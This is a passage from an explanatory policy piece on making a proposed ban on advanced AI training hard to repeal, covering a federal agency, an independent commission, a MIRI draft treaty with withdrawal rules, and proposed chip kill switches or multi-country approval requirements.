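### Making a ban hard to repeal

The Sanders–Casar penalties would deter companies and engineers from breaking the law, but they wouldn't stop a later Congress from repealing it. Companies that obeyed would still exist and would still want it repealed.

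The proposed federal agency offers only modest protection, since a president who opposed the ban could choose its head, and its board of outside experts could only advise. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms. But a president might still dismiss them, as Trump did with a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

A treaty would make a ban harder to repeal, because a government that lifted it would also break a promise to other countries. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its executive council could weaken it only by consensus, which would give both the United States and China a veto. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and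 built weapons despite sanctions. The United States also withdrew in 2019 from a missile treaty with no end date.

Advocates mention stronger safeguards that their draft treaty leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure would fix the weakness noted in section 9 by keeping companies from quickly resuming training after a repeal. But even if Congress repealed the ban, American companies would still need other governments' permission to use their own chips. Many senators would see that as a reason to reject the treaty, which needs 67 votes.
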